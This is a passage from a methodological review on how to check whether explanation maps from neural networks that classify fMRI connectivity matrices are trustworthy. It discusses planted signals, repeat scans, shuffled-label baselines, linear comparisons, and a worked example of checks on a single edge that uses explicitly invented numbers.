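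### Whether success carries over to real data

Failure on planted data is more informative than success. If a map marks the wrong entries when the signal is simple and the network is accurate, it deserves little trust on harder data of the same kind. Success may only mean that the planted signal suited the method. Clark and colleagues caution that their moving shapes stood out more than most objects in real pictures do, because the networks needed a strong signal to learn the task. They also concede that a benchmark could be too strict and reject a method that works well enough in practice.

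One compromise is to add an artificial signal to real data. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added three to five artificial lesions to brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions in each scan were either all compact or all irregular, and a VGG-16 network was trained to classify which. Explanation methods differed greatly in how well they located the lesions, even when they were applied to the same network and scored only on images it had classified correctly. Their performance also depended on the data used for pre-training. Networks first trained on ImageNet classified the lesions more accurately than networks first trained on brain scans, but their maps seemed to contain more of the brain's ordinary structure.

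*Resting State fMRI Functional Connectivity-Based Classification Using a Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* describes a small test of this kind on connectivity matrices. The researchers took one healthy person's matrix of 499 regions and replaced the rows and columns of one, five or ten random regions with a patient's. They made 75 noisy copies of each matrix, original and altered, trained the network with whole-row filters, and ranked the regions by the size of their filter weights. The ranking found the single altered region, four of the five and four of the ten. Ten regions picked at random would include 0.2 of the ten altered ones on average, so the weights were informative, although the ranking missed six.

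This test was easier than a real study. The planted changes followed whole rows, which suits whole-row filters. All 150 matrices also came from two people, so the network did not have to handle natural differences between individuals. The ranking used filter weights, and a class activation map of the same network might have done better or worse.

A map from a study with few scans can also miss half of the relevant edges, even when the mapping method is sound. *Graph Classification using Signal-Subgraphs* (2011) tested two statistical methods on simulated brain networks in which only certain edges depended on the class. With 49 samples, one method found about 40 percent of these edges and the other about 50 percent, even though the simulated data met their assumptions.

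Researchers can test a map by planting a known difference in their own data. They divide healthy people into two groups at random, change a few edges in one group, train the same kind of network and compute the same kind of map. The change should be small enough that the network is no more accurate than the real classifier, or the test will be too easy. Some of the changed edges should have no region in common, since real differences may not follow rows.

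Correlations also constrain one another. If the edges A–B and B–C are both 0.8, A–C cannot be lower than 0.28. Editing one entry can create a matrix that no set of signals could produce, and the network might learn to detect the inconsistency. Editing the regions' signals before calculating the correlations avoids this, but it also changes other edges, which should then be listed as planted too.

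A test with a planted edge can expose a list of region names that is off by one row, because the edge would appear under the wrong name. It can also show that the method cannot find an edge of realistic strength. But it checks only the procedure and doesn't show which edges the network trained on the real diagnoses has used.

### Scanning the same person again

A map that is supposed to describe something lasting about a person should look similar when the person returns for another scan. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested this with data from 875 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of ageing and dementia. Their average age was 73, and 464 had no cognitive impairment, 315 had mild impairment and 94 had dementia.

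They trained a fully connected neural network on the 19,900 edges between 200 brain regions to predict scores on two cognitive tests, the MMSE and the ADAS-Cog13. To explain a prediction, they divided the regions into seven brain networks. For each one, they set all edges touching it to zero and recorded how much the predicted score changed, which gave seven importance values per scan. They then used rank correlation to measure how well the order of these values agreed between two scans, and averaged the results over three training runs.

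| Compared scans | Agreement for MMSE | Agreement for ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan (132 people) | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Two visits by the same person (74 people) | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Visits by two different people (the same 74, paired at random) | 0.463 | 0.472 |

With seven items, swapping two adjacent items gives a correlation of 0.96, about the same as in the first row. If the top item falls to fifth place and the last two swap, the correlation is 0.61, as in the second row. If the top item falls to sixth place, it is 0.46.

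The high agreement between halves is weak evidence of lasting traits. The halves were the odd and even images from one session, and the software had kept only fluctuations of ten seconds or more per cycle, so both halves contained largely the same signal. When Bhat and colleagues limited the comparison to the 74 people with repeat visits, the halves still agreed at about 0.94.

Explanations from two visits by the same person agree at 0.61, but those for two strangers already agree at about 0.46, because the model ranks the seven brain networks in a similar order for nearly everyone. The remaining 0.15 is specific to the person. None of the 10,000 random pairings of the 74 people reached the agreement of the true pairs, so this difference is not due to chance, but it covers only about a quarter of the distance from 0.46 to perfect agreement. A doctor who told a patient that a certain brain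 network explained their predicted score would mostly be describing the average participant.

Some of the drop between visits may not come from unreliable explanations. The median interval was two years, long enough for an elderly person's brain to change. The researchers also adjusted the scans for differences between scanning protocols when they compared halves, but not when they compared visits. Some of the agreement between strangers may come from the method, which sets an edge between two brain networks to zero for both networks and so links their importance values.

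The network also predicted poorly, explaining 5 percent of the variation in MMSE scores and 9 percent in ADAS-Cog13 scores. Bhat and colleagues suggest that such a weak network may respond mainly to patterns common to whole groups, in which case a better one might give more individualized explanations.

The study did not use class activation maps or a convolutional network, so its findings apply to them only by analogy. Its design can be reused directly, though. Anyone with repeat scans can compute maps for both visits and check whether one person's two maps agree more closely than maps from different people. Good agreement would still not show that the maps are faithful.

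Results can also fail to repeat across studies. In *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies that used graph neural networks to classify ADHD, autism, depression or schizophrenia. Most of the networks performed well, but the features they highlighted varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a few regions recurred. Most studies had checked their findings only against earlier publications.

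### Maps from networks that had nothing to learn

A high value for an edge in the map means little unless researchers know how high the values get when the diagnoses are unrelated to the data. They can find out by shuffling the diagnoses, training new networks and computing their maps in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues used shuffled labels to see whether maps of digits changed. With a connectivity matrix, researchers can also compare the maps edge by edge, because each entry stands for the same connection in every person.

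The comparison must account for the number of edges. Among 6,670 edges, about 330 would exceed the 95th percentile of their own shuffled values by chance. A stricter rule compares each edge with the hottest edge in each shuffled map. If there is nothing to find, the hottest edge in the real map has only a 1 in 100 chance of being hotter than every edge in all 99 shuffled maps. The maps also need a common scale, such as each edge's share of the total heat, because a network that has memorized random labels may have steeper gradients than one that has learned a rule. If the real map is an average over many networks, each shuffled map must also be an average over many networks.

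This comparison can rule out heat that comes only from the shape of the filters, from edges that vary a lot in everybody, or from how the researchers processed the map. It cannot by itself separate the disease from whatever accompanies it. If most patients are men, shuffling the labels breaks their link with sex as well as with the diagnosis, so edges that predict sex would still stand out in the real map. Swapping labels only between people of the same sex and the same hospital preserves any imbalance in either. The shuffled networks can then learn these imbalances too, so edges that are hot because of them no longer stand out.

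To test whether row order affects the maps, researchers can train networks on reordered matrices and put the resulting maps back into the original order before comparing them. Reordering the regions is enough for square filters, but whole-row filters require shuffling the individual edges, as Leming and Suckling did. Maps also vary between networks trained on the same row order, because training starts from random weights. Row order therefore matters only if maps from different orders agree less than maps from the same order.

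A simple linear model offers another comparison, as long as researchers don't read its weights as importance. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* points out that an edge that reflects only head movement can have as large a weight as one that reflects cognition. Researchers can instead use the covariance of each edge with the model's output, as in the Pattern method described earlier and in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

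*Multilayer meta-matching* used such covariances, from a relatively simple model trained on a full dataset, as a stand-in for the unknown correct answer. The model may itself have missed a pattern or learned a wrong one. If the network's map resembles the linear one, the network probably found little that a simpler analysis would have missed. If the maps differ and the network is clearly more accurate, it may have found a combination of edges that a linear model cannot represent. If they differ and the accuracy is the same, there is no reason to trust one map more than the other.

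Simpler models often match the accuracy of more complex ones. In the study that planted altered regions, two linear methods did about as well as the convolutional network on real patients, with no significant difference on any measure of connectivity. In *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, Ding, Dan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognize seven tasks from one scan and tested them on a repeat scan. A plain fully connected network was right 93.5 percent of the time, and five graph networks were right between 73.0 and 88.8 percent of the time.

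The simplest comparison uses no model. Clark and colleagues included the input image among their baselines, and the equivalent here is the average connectivity matrix. Applying the Grad-CAM formula directly to the input produces a paler copy of the matrix, and comparing the map with the average matrix would reveal this immediately.

### One edge, check by check

Suppose a convolutional network distinguishes patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.70, and the average map is hottest at the edge between the right putamen and the left precentral gyrus. Researchers might want to claim that the network used this edge, that the two groups differ in it, or that it matters biologically. So far, they have earned none of these claims. With invented results, the checks might go like this:

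1. **Planted signal.** The researchers plant a weak difference in a random edge of healthy people's matrices and repeat this 50 times. In 40 runs, the planted edge is among the ten hottest, under its correct name. The procedure can find such an edge, but this says nothing about the putamen.
2. **Shuffled labels.** The edge has 0.4 percent of the map's heat. The hottest edge in any of 99 shuffled maps has 0.2 percent. The heat therefore depends on something connected with the diagnosis. No claim is earned yet, because a map can respond to the labels and still mark the wrong place.
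3. **Reordered edges.** In 19 of 20 networks trained on differently shuffled edges, this edge remains among the hottest. Its heat is unlikely to come from its neighbours in the table.
4. **Exchanged values.** The researchers leave the original network unchanged and exchange this edge's values at random among the people in the test set. The AUROC falls from 0.700 to 0.694. Doing the same with each of 200 other edges that vary about as much lowers it by 0.002 at most. They can now claim that the network used the edge.
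5. **Group comparison.** In people whose scans played no part in training, the edge averages 0.30 in patients and 0.36 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the samples are large enough to exclude chance, the researchers can claim that the groups differ in it.
6. **Matching.** Among patients and healthy people with similar head movement, age, sex and medication, the difference shrinks from 0.06 to 0.05, and another hospital finds about the same. These factors explain little of the difference.

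The fourth check needs the 200 other edges for comparison. The UK Biobank occlusion test had no such comparison, so its small drops in accuracy were hard to interpret. If exchanging the edge's values had made no difference, the network might still use that edge along with others that carry the same information. To test this, the researchers would have to exchange the values of the whole group at once.

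The fourth and fifth checks can also disagree. Haufe and colleagues list this kind of exchange among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables. If the AUROC had fallen but the group averages had been equal, the network might have used the edge to subtract head movement from another edge, or the edge might have mattered only in combination with others. Only the first claim would then hold. Conversely, the groups may differ in thousands of edges that the network does not use.

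To make a claim about one patient, the researchers would also need repeat scans of that patient, and the maps from those scans would have to resemble each other more than they resemble other people's maps.

None of these checks establishes the biological claim. The weaker connection could be a cause of the illness, a consequence of it or a sign that the brain is compensating for it. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input can change a model's output without affecting the condition the model predicts, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease. To find out whether the connection affects the illness, researchers would have to change it, for instance by brain stimulation, and see whether the patients' symptoms change.
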